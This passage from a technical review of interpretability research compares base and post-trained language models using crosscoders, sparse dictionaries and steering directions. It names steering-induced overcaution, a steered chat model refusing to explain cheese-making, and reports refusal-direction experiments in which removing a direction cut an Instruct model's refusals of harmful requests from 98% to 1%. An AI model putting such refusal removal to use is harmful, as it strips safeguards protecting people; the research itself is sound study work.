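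Steering both models with both directions would help separate the three explanations. The predictions are roughly these:

| Why the direction changed | Each model steered with its own direction | Chat model steered with the base direction | Texts that score highest along each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New use | different effects | not the chat direction's effect | much the same |
| Later weights rotated too | same effect | little effect | much the same |
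| Second concept merged in | chat model shows the old effect plus another | old effect only | partly different |

This works best for latents with cosines near zero. At a cosine of 0.85, the base direction should keep 85% of its effect if later layers have rotated along with the concept and respond in proportion to how much of the direction they read is present. That would be hard to tell from no rotation. To compare effects on the output, one can record how each intervention changes next-token probabilities on the same prompts, with a random direction of equal length as a control.

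The last column needs care in a crosscoder, because each latent has a single activation for both models and therefore the same top texts in both. One can project each model's activations onto that model's direction for the latent and rank the texts separately. If the lists differ, a larger dictionary may split the merged concepts into separate latents. Leask and colleagues give some support for matching latents across dictionary sizes by direction. In two GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, similarity of direction predicted similarity of firing well for pairs with cosines above 0.5 (R² of 0.87).

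Without such tests, it is easy to read too much into a rotation. Sinha and colleagues report that tuning their instruct models with DPO rotated many shared latents. They conclude that this damaged the models' representation of which answers people prefer. As evidence, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. After DPO, the best accuracy fell from 84.4% to 80.3% for Llama and from 89.0% to 84.7% for Qwen, but stayed the same for SmolLM.

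Rotation alone could not have caused that drop, because the team trained a new classifier for each model, and each classifier could have learned the rotated direction. Llama and Qwen also scored slightly higher on the MT-Bench conversation test after DPO. The team placed each crosscoder around the layer where the classifier did best, so they compared Llama at layers 12 to 14 for DPO but at layers 10 to 12 for two other methods. Some of the difference in rotation between methods may therefore come from the difference in layers.

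### Steering base and tuned models with each other's directions

The closest study to the proposed experiment uses directions for whole behaviors, not dictionary latents. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's Instruct version and with a version that other researchers fine-tuned on Tulu, a public instruction dataset.

For each model, they computed a truthfulness direction, the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. These directions were very similar across the models. They then used the directions to flip the models' judgments between "TRUE" and "FALSE", measuring success on a scale where 1 is a complete flip. The base model's direction still worked after chat tuning. In the Instruct model, it scored between 0.66 and 0.90 on six sets of statements, and the Instruct model's own direction scored between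 0.62 and 0.88.

The base model's refusal direction, by contrast, had a very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned models. The team added each direction on 100 harmless requests to provoke refusals and removed it on 100 harmful requests to prevent them.

| Model | Direction taken from | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no steering | 1% | 21% |
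| Base | base | 59% | 17% |
| Tulu | no steering | 1% | 99% |
| Tulu | Tulu | 100% | 79% |
| Tulu | base | 85% | 99% |
| Instruct | no steering | 0% | 98% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 100% | 1% |
| Instruct | Tulu | 98% | 36% |
| Instruct | base | 8% | 95% |

The team conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base direction transfers poorly. The Instruct model's results fit this, but adding the base direction to the Tulu model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, despite the very low cosine between that direction and the model's own. So two directions can differ greatly and still have a similar effect when added. Removing the base direction from the Tulu model changed nothing, which suggests the model doesn't normally depend on it to refuse.

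The low cosine may have causes other than rotation. The team searched all layers and token positions for the most effective direction in each model, and if the chosen layers differ, the directions may differ for that reason alone. The base model also refused only 21% of the harmful requests, but its direction is an average over all of them, so it may mostly represent "this request is harmful" and only slightly "I am about to refuse".

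If later weights had rotated along with the concepts, directions should fail to transfer both from base to chat and from chat to base. Du and colleagues found that the base refusal direction transferred poorly to the chat model in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but earlier work had shown that the chat direction does control refusal in the base versions of both. The base model's later layers could apparently already respond to the chat model's refusal direction, even if the base model seldom produced it. The two studies may have formatted their prompts differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

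Factual knowledge showed the opposite asymmetry. The team copied activations at single tokens from one model into the other while the models judged simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. Copying from the base model into a tuned model almost always transferred the fact, but the reverse often failed. The tuned models could still use the base model's representations, and had also developed new ones that the base model could not use. This is also hard to reconcile with a single rotation of all representations, but the copied activations contain many latents, so the result doesn't show what happened to any one of them.

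### An old direction with a new effect

In their backtracking experiment, Ward and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the direction stays the same but its effect changes. They studied reasoning training rather than chat tuning.

The reasoning model first wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o labeled the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked. The steering direction worked best when taken from layer 10 of 32, at tokens 8 to 13 positions before the backtracking began. That window usually covers the start of the previous sentence, so the direction reflects something in the model's state before it writes "Wait".

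The direction's base and reasoning versions have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so it would count as rotated under the 0.9 cut-off. But the steering result doesn't depend on this rotation, because the team added the same vector to both models and only the reasoning model backtracked.

In the reasoning model, adding the direction had a much larger effect than adding the average activation or random noise, scaling up the existing activations, or adding directions for deduction or for setting up a problem. This rules out some simpler explanations. Random noise did have some effect, and the outputs were still coherent, so this model may tend to backtrack whenever something disturbs its activations.

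The team also tested whether the direction simply makes the word "wait" more likely. They projected it directly onto the model's output vocabulary and found that it did not favor "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did favor such words but were less effective for steering. The layers after layer 10 must therefore process the direction before it affects the wording, and they do so only in the reasoning model.

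The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The team detected backtracking by counting words such as "wait", and when they read the flagged sentences, about 83% were real backtracking. GPT-4o accepted 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking without steering, but only 48% with the strongest steering. So some of the measured increase is probably extra uses of "wait" with no change of approach.

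*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), which the experiment builds on, found that reasoning models backtrack in a larger share of their sentences than ordinary models do. Since ordinary models also backtrack, though less often, the direction may have an effect in the base model that is too small for a word count to detect. A more sensitive test would give the base model a half-finished solution written by the reasoning model and measure how much the direction changes the probability that the next sentence starts with "Wait".

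Even if the direction has no effect at all in the base model, the reason may be missing signals at layer 10 rather than different weights in the later layers. Ward's team suspect that the direction is one of several signals that combine to cause backtracking, partly because it worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. The base model's later layers may respond to this combination in the same way, but the other signals may be absent. One could test this by taking the base model's activations at layer 10, adding the direction, and running the reasoning model's remaining layers on the result. If backtracking appears, the change is in the later layers.

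### Changed connections between latents

A latent can have a new effect without changing itself, if a later latent starts to respond to it. For two latents linked directly through the residual stream, Lindsey's team estimate the connection from the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder vector:

$$w_{i \to j} = e_j \cdot d_i$$

Suppose latent $i$ has the direction (1, 0) in both models. In the base model, a later latent $j$ has the encoder vector (0, 1), so the connection is 0. After tuning, the encoder vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the connection is 0.6. Latent $i$ now helps to activate latent $j$, but the strength ratio, overlap and cosine for latent $i$ are still 1. A dictionary at the earlier layer would show no change. A dictionary at the later layer would show $j$ firing in new contexts, but not that $i$ caused it.

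*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* studies such changes directly rather than by comparing activations. Hu, Ward and their co-authors froze a base model's MLPs and trained a small sparse network beside each one to supply what reasoning training had added. They mainly analyzed Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model built on it. When they gave the reasoning model the base model's MLPs without these networks, it showed little sign of reasoning, even though its attention weights and all its other parameters were the tuned ones.

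They traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 latents in the added networks, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these latents shortened answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Much of the computation that led to hesitation still ran through the base model's weights. That fits Ward's finding that the reasoning model makes new use of something the base model already represents. But this result, like Ward's, comes from reasoning training rather than chat tuning, and it comes from a different model family.

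Rotation is a problem for this method too. According to the paper, a latent in an added network may stand for a new computation, or for an old one whose output now has a slightly different direction or a different size.

One could measure connections in a base and chat pair by experiment. The experimenter would pick a latent that looks unchanged, raise it by the same amount at the same token in both models, and record which latents respond at later layers. This requires dictionaries shared by the two models at several layers, but most published comparisons cover only one layer. The experiment would be most informative for the tens of thousands of latents with cosines above 0.9, which researchers have had little reason to examine so far.

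## How much of post-training is reweighting of existing latents?

At the layers researchers have tested, latents already in the base model can describe most of a chat model's activations, and few latents look new. It is much less clear how much of the chat model's behavior these old latents account for, because a large share of the behavioral change is in the part of the activations that dictionaries fail to reconstruct. A more basic problem is that a new direction can look like several old latents with changed strengths.

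### A version of the claim that could fail

The claim that post-training reweights existing latents is trivially true if any combination of latents counts as reweighting. A dictionary of 65,536 directions normally spans all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, so any chat activation exactly equals some combination of base latents, even if it represents concepts the base model never had.

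A testable version has to limit the combination. It could say that at nearly every token,

$$x^{\text{chat}}(t) \approx c^{\text{base}} + \sum_j g_j(t)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad g_j(t) \ge 0$$

The strengths $g_j$ can differ freely from those in the base model, but the directions and the offset stay fixed. The error and the number of active latents should be no larger than when the dictionary reconstructs the base model's activations. The chat model should also behave normally when this sum replaces its real activation.

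Suppose a base dictionary uses 100 latents per token and leaves 20% of the variance unexplained. If the same dictionary leaves 30% unexplained on the chat model, or needs 150 latents to get back to 20%, tuning has added something that the old latents represent inefficiently. A concept whose direction rotated during tuning would also count against the claim that tuning reweights existing latents, unless the whole activation space rotated with it.

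### Rebuilding chat activations from a base dictionary

The first tests of base dictionaries on tuned models, in 2024, gave mixed results. Base dictionaries transferred well to the chat version of Mistral-7B. On a version tuned for mathematics, the variance explained fell from 68% to 58%, and the average number of active latents per token rose from 83 to 90. On a version of Gemma v1 2B tuned to write Python, the base dictionary did far worse than predicting the mean activation and used 85 latents per token instead of 54.

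Galichin and colleagues ran a broader test on six pairs of base and chat models. They trained each base dictionary on 2 billion tokens of web text and fixed the number of active latents at 100, so a failure could only appear as a higher fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). On the base model, switching from web text to conversations raised the FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2–3%. These figures are probably percentage points. If they are relative increases, the absolute changes are several times smaller.

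Only the second step measures the effect of chat tuning. More than half of the total rise came from the change in text, so comparing a base model on web pages with a chat model on conversations would overstate the effect of tuning.

For comparison, the team also trained dictionaries on the chat models' activations for conversations. The base dictionaries did about 9% worse than these. That gap overstates the effect of tuning, because the chat dictionaries also benefited from training on conversations. But they trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, and the gap might have been larger with more training. A fairer comparison would train one dictionary on the base model's activations for conversations and another on the chat model's, then test both on the chat model.

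Whether a rise of 2–3 points is small depends on how much the activations changed between the two models. If the missed part of the change is perpendicular to the error the base dictionary already made, a rise of 2.5 points means the dictionary misses about a quarter of a change that amounts to 10% of the variance, but most of one that amounts to 3%. The team's data on web text give a rough lower limit on the size of the change. If activations are equally long, the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9 would by themselves contribute a change of about 3% of the squared length. Reporting the FVU next to the total size of the change would settle whether the rise is small.

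An average over tokens also barely reflects rare concepts. If a new direction appears at one token in a thousand and accounts for 5% of the variance there, missing it completely raises the FVU by 0.005 percentage points. Many of the questions people have about chat tuning, such as how a model handles dangerous requests, involve concepts that could be about this rare in ordinary conversation.

### The Qwen exception

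In the Qwen2.5 models, the base dictionaries lost almost nothing in any of these steps. Galichin's team attributes this to the large amount of conversation data in Qwen's pretraining, which would make its base and chat models more alike.

If they are right, Qwen is an easy case for the reweighting claim, because its base models would already have many of the latents that chat tuning builds or strengthens in other families. The comparison would then miss how those latents arose. But the explanation seems incomplete, because the dictionaries for all three families were trained on web text, and it remains unclear why Qwen's could reconstruct activations from conversations outside their training data. Qwen may represent conversations with much the same directions as web text. Or a few directions with very high variance may dominate its activations, in which case changes in the others would barely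 affect the FVU.

This matters because much of the evidence on reinforcement learning also comes from Qwen. *SAEPO* (2026) uses a frozen dictionary, trained on web text, to guide reinforcement learning of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and code. The paper checks that the dictionary still works after training by running the same texts through the model before and after. The dictionary's reconstructions have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the base model's activations, and the paper reports that the similarity stays high after training. Of the 1,000 latents that fired most often in the base model, between 94.3% and 97.1% were still among the top 1,000 afterwards.

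This overlap is good evidence that reinforcement learning left the most common latents in place. It fits the finding by Du's team that only about ten latents changed substantially in strength during such training. But the most common latents are probably the most generic, and the overlap wouldn't change if every latent doubled in strength or if a rare latent began to fire in new contexts.

### Counting latents by class

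Another approach is to train a crosscoder on both models and count the latents in each class. Minder and colleagues report these counts for two crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents. The last row of the table gives the remaining latents.

| Class | BatchTopK | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 62,373 (84.6%) | 53,569 (72.7%) |
| Chat-only | 134 (0.2%) | 3,176 (4.3%) |
| Base-only | 5 (under 0.1%) | 1,437 (1.9%) |
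| Everything else | 11,216 (15.2%) | 15,546 (21.1%) |

The BatchTopK column is more reliable, since most of the chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed the Latent Scaling test. If we count chat-only latents as new, about one in 550 latents is new.

Not all shared latents are examples of reweighting, though. The shared band is so narrow that most latents that tuning clearly strengthened or weakened fall in the last row instead. At most about 15% of the dictionary is reweighted in this sense, and most of the rest kept about the same strength. Many shared latents also have rotated directions, which doesn't fit well with the claim that post-training reweights existing latents.

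Some latents in the last row may be dead. In the L1 crosscoder, 7.8% of latents, or about 5,750, were dead. Minder's team exclude dead latents from their analyses. If they also left them out of these counts, the dead latents are in the last row, because that row was calculated by subtraction. If they included them, many are probably in the shared band, because each latent's two directions start out identical and training should change them little if the latent is dead.

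The shares also depend on the dictionary. An independently trained L1 crosscoder for the same two models has 16,384 latents, of which 89.4% are shared and 1.6% are chat-only. Its training text lacked Gemma's chat template, which may partly explain the lower chat-only share.

The BatchTopK crosscoders had no tuning-only latents in the medical and reasoning pairs, but that only rules out latents above the fivefold cut-off. In the medical pair, 13 latents had both versions of the Latent Scaling ratio below 0.2, which suggests they were largely specific to the tuned model. The reasoning pair had none, and Gemma's base and chat pair had 301. Further tuning on medicine therefore seems to add some latents, but far fewer than chat tuning does.

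*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) suggests that the answer also depends on the training method. The paper trains a single crosscoder on a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version with reinforcement learning, then scores how strongly each latent belongs to each model. In both Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning produced many latents that belonged strongly to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mostly preserves and reweights shared latents.

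This is a problem for the claim that post-training generally reweights existing latents, because chat tuning usually includes supervised fine-tuning. However, a model-specific crosscoder latent can represent an old concept that fires in new contexts, so the evidence for a difference between the two methods is stronger than the evidence for how many concepts are new.

Counting latents also weights them all equally, even though the BatchTopK latents that closed half of the behavioral gap early in the answer make up only about 2% of the dictionary.

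### Rebuilding the chat model's behavior

In the same experiment, Minder and colleagues measured how much of the gap the whole crosscoder captures. Each activation is the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They took each part from either the base model or the chat model, added the two together, and ran the rest of the chat model on the sum.

They measured the gap with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, on 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. The table shows how much of the gap each combination closed.

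| Reconstruction from | Error from | Gap closed, full answers | Gap closed, tokens 2–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0% | 0% |
| Chat | Base | 59% | 78% |
| Base | Chat | slightly more than 59% | much less than 78% |
| Chat | Chat | 100% | 100% |

The two crosscoders gave almost identical results. Early in the answer, where the two models differ most, the latents capture most of the change. Over full answers, the unexplained error accounts for at least as much of the change as all the latents together. The BatchTopK crosscoder leaves only about 12% of the variance unexplained, so much of the behavioral difference lies in a small part of the activation. It is therefore risky to infer from a small rise in the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) that a dictionary has captured what matters about chat tuning.

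The two effects add up to more than 100%, so they overlap. The reconstruction and the error seem to contain some of the same information about how the chat model should answer, so we can't attribute 59% of the change to the latents and the other 41% to the error.

The percentages also make the change in predictions look larger than it is, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between two distributions when they are close. Closing 59% of the KL gap leaves 41%, and the square root of 0.41 is 0.64, so about 64% of the original difference remains. By this approximation, the latents moved the predictions only about a third of the way to the chat model's.

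The team inserted every latent, including the chat-only ones, and used the chat model's directions. The 59% therefore measures how much of the change the crosscoder captures with old and new latents together. Even closing the whole gap wouldn't have shown that tuning reweights old latents.

To test the reweighting claim, researchers would have to rebuild the chat activation from a frozen base dictionary, add the base model's error, and measure the gap in the same way. Neither Minder's team nor Galichin's team reports this test.

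All the combinations also run through the upper half of the chat model, which tuning has changed. The gap therefore covers only changes visible at the middle layer. If tuning changed how later layers respond to the same activation, that change is present in every row of the table.

Much of the behavioral change comes from very few tokens. Minder's team used the chat model's activations only at the chat template's markers and the base model's everywhere else. This closed the gap between the two models at least as well as using the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents. A base dictionary is trained on web text, which doesn't contain these markers. If tuning builds new latents at the markers, a reconstruction score averaged over whole conversations would hardly change.

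### Does tuning write in new directions?

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) seems to contradict the reweighting claim directly. It studies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a tuning method that freezes a model's weights and adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to some of them. Prasanth K tuned Gemma 2 9B this way on 10,000 instruction-following examples, using four sizes of adapter. For each adapter and each of six layers, the paper trains an SAE on the difference between the tuned model's activations and the base model's.

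Few latents in these SAEs closely matched any latent in a published dictionary for the base model. The best match had an average cosine similarity of about 0.07, and at most 0.02% of latents had a match above 0.7. Reconstructing the differences with the base dictionary gave an error larger than the differences themselves at every layer. The paper concludes that adapters work in directions that base dictionaries don't fully capture.

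The chance level for the cosine is about 0.066, rather than the zero that the paper assumes. The paper takes the best match among 16,384 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and 0.066 is roughly the average best match for a random vector. Zero is the expected cosine with a single random direction. The typical adapter latent is therefore hardly closer to the base dictionary than a random vector would be.

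That could mean that tuning introduced entirely new directions, or that most SAE latents barely moved from their random starting weights because each SAE had only about a million token vectors to learn from. In the results the paper lists, between about 40 and 100 latents per SAE had a match above 0.3, which random vectors practically never reach. If only a few hundred latents had learned anything, those matches would be a substantial overlap with old directions. Weighting each latent by how much it contributes to the reconstruction would show which explanation is right.

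The paper's comparison of whole subspaces has the same problem. The average angle between the main directions of the two dictionaries is about 74 degrees, but random subspaces of that size would average about 77 degrees.

The base dictionary's failure to reconstruct the differences isn't good evidence against pure reweighting either, because it could fail even if tuning only reweighted existing latents. When tuning weakens a latent, the difference is negative along that latent's direction, and a dictionary whose strengths can't be negative can't use that latent to represent the change. The dictionary also adds its constant offset to every reconstruction, even though subtracting one activation from another has already removed most of any constant part.

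The adapters may also have had little effect. The tuned models gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, which Prasanth K considers the study's main limitation. The SAEs trained on the differences did reconstruct held-out differences with much less error, so the adapters changed activations systematically, but this doesn't show whether the directions were old or new. Overall, the study is weak evidence against reweighting.

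### Old directions, new computation

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* raises a better objection, which is that a description of activations can miss what tuning did to the computation behind them. The small sparse network $T$ that the paper trains beside each base MLP supplies what reasoning training changed:

$$\text{MLP}^{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}^{\text{base}}(x) + T(x)$$

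These networks reproduced the reasoning model closely with very few active latents. The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Disagreement with the reasoning model |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, plus $T$ with 0.1 active latents per token | 13.6% |
| The same, plus $T$ with 10 active latents per token | 9.2% |
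| The same, with its MLPs fine-tuned to match instead | 8.5% |

By comparison, a network that models a whole MLP this way typically needs 20 to 200 active latents. Reasoning training therefore changed the computation sparsely. About half of the added latents looked like ordinary language latents, firing on punctuation or common words, and only 9% looked specific to reasoning.

The paper's analysis of the word "Wait" shows how new computation can produce what looks like reweighting. In one example, the model has just reached a correct answer, and its most likely next word is "Wait". The added latents that contribute most to this prediction push the output toward hesitation words. They take their input mainly from what the base model already represents and from other added latents that fire at fixed positions in the prompt template.

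Both groups of added latents are necessary. Adding only the template latents to the model with base MLPs, without the rest of $T$ or any other change, gave 0.2 uses of "wait" per thousand tokens. Adding only the hesitation latents gave 1.5, and adding both groups gave 5.5, the same rate as with all the added latents.

If the base model already had a latent for hesitation words, a dictionary of activations would show it firing in new contexts after tuning. Calling this reweighting would correctly describe the activations, but it would leave out the new rule that makes the latent fire, which is arguably what the model learned. Reweighting is compatible with new computation, because any change tuning makes to a latent's strength or contexts must come from a change in the weights. The reweighting claim is therefore about which directions a model uses, and a model can learn a lot without adding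 new ones.

This evidence comes from reasoning training, and the paper doesn't model changes to attention.

### How a new direction can pass for old latents

Even a perfect reconstruction from old latents doesn't prove that tuning added nothing. Suppose a base dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). At some token, the base activation is (3, 1, 0), so the latents have strengths 3, 1 and 0. Tuning then adds a new concept with strength 2 along (0, 0, 1), and the activation becomes (3, 1, 2). The old latents can rebuild this exactly:

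$$1.5\,(1, 0, 0) + 1\,(0, 1, 0) + 2.5\,(0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 1, 2)$$

Tuning changed neither the first latent's concept nor the third's, but someone judging by the strengths would conclude that it halved the first latent and made the third fire in a new context. Comparing sparsity wouldn't expose this mistake, because a dictionary with a latent for the new concept would also need three active latents.

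In a large space, an exact fit with so few latents is unlikely to occur by chance, but a partial fit is easy to find. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and tuning adds another random direction. The closest latent has a cosine of about 0.09 with the new direction and accounts for less than 1% of its squared length. The closest 64 latents together account for about a quarter, and the closest 100 for about a third.

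The 64 chat-chosen latents in the refusal experiment accounted for 26% of the refusal direction. That is less impressive than it looks, because this calculation gives about the same figure for a completely new direction. Galichin's team didn't choose the latents by their closeness to the refusal direction, but their selection rule tends to pick close ones, because a latent fires more strongly when the activation moves along its encoder vector. Real dictionaries aren't random, so the true chance level may differ. One could measure it by adding an artificial direction to the activations on harmful requests and choosing latents in the same way.

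The opposite mistake is also possible, because the base model may have a concept for which the dictionary never learned a latent.

The chat-only latents in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder show how hard it is to decide how much of post-training is reweighting. Minder and colleagues describe latents that fire when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information, tells a joke, or asks for a summary or a rewrite. Others respond to the requested length of an answer or to questions the model lacks the information to answer. At least some of these latents affect behavior. When the team steered the chat model with a latent for harmful requests, the model first refused to explain how to make cheese, then gave some general information.

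The base model probably represents jokes and summaries, since recognizing them helps to predict the text that follows. The crosscoder provides some evidence for this. For the 15 chat-only latents that the team describes in detail, the component along the latent's chat direction was 6% to 43% as large in the reconstructed base activations as in the reconstructed chat activations. Some of the base component could be interference from unrelated concepts.

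Many of these latents also fire largely on the template's markers, which account for 68% of activations for the joke latent and 97% for a latent that fires after the model has refused a request. Chat tuning may have taught the model to carry a judgment the base model could already make about the user's message to the place where the answer begins. One could call the result a new latent, because it has its own direction and fires where the base model had nothing similar, or an old concept in a new context. The crosscoder cannot distinguish these cases, as Minder's team acknowledge.
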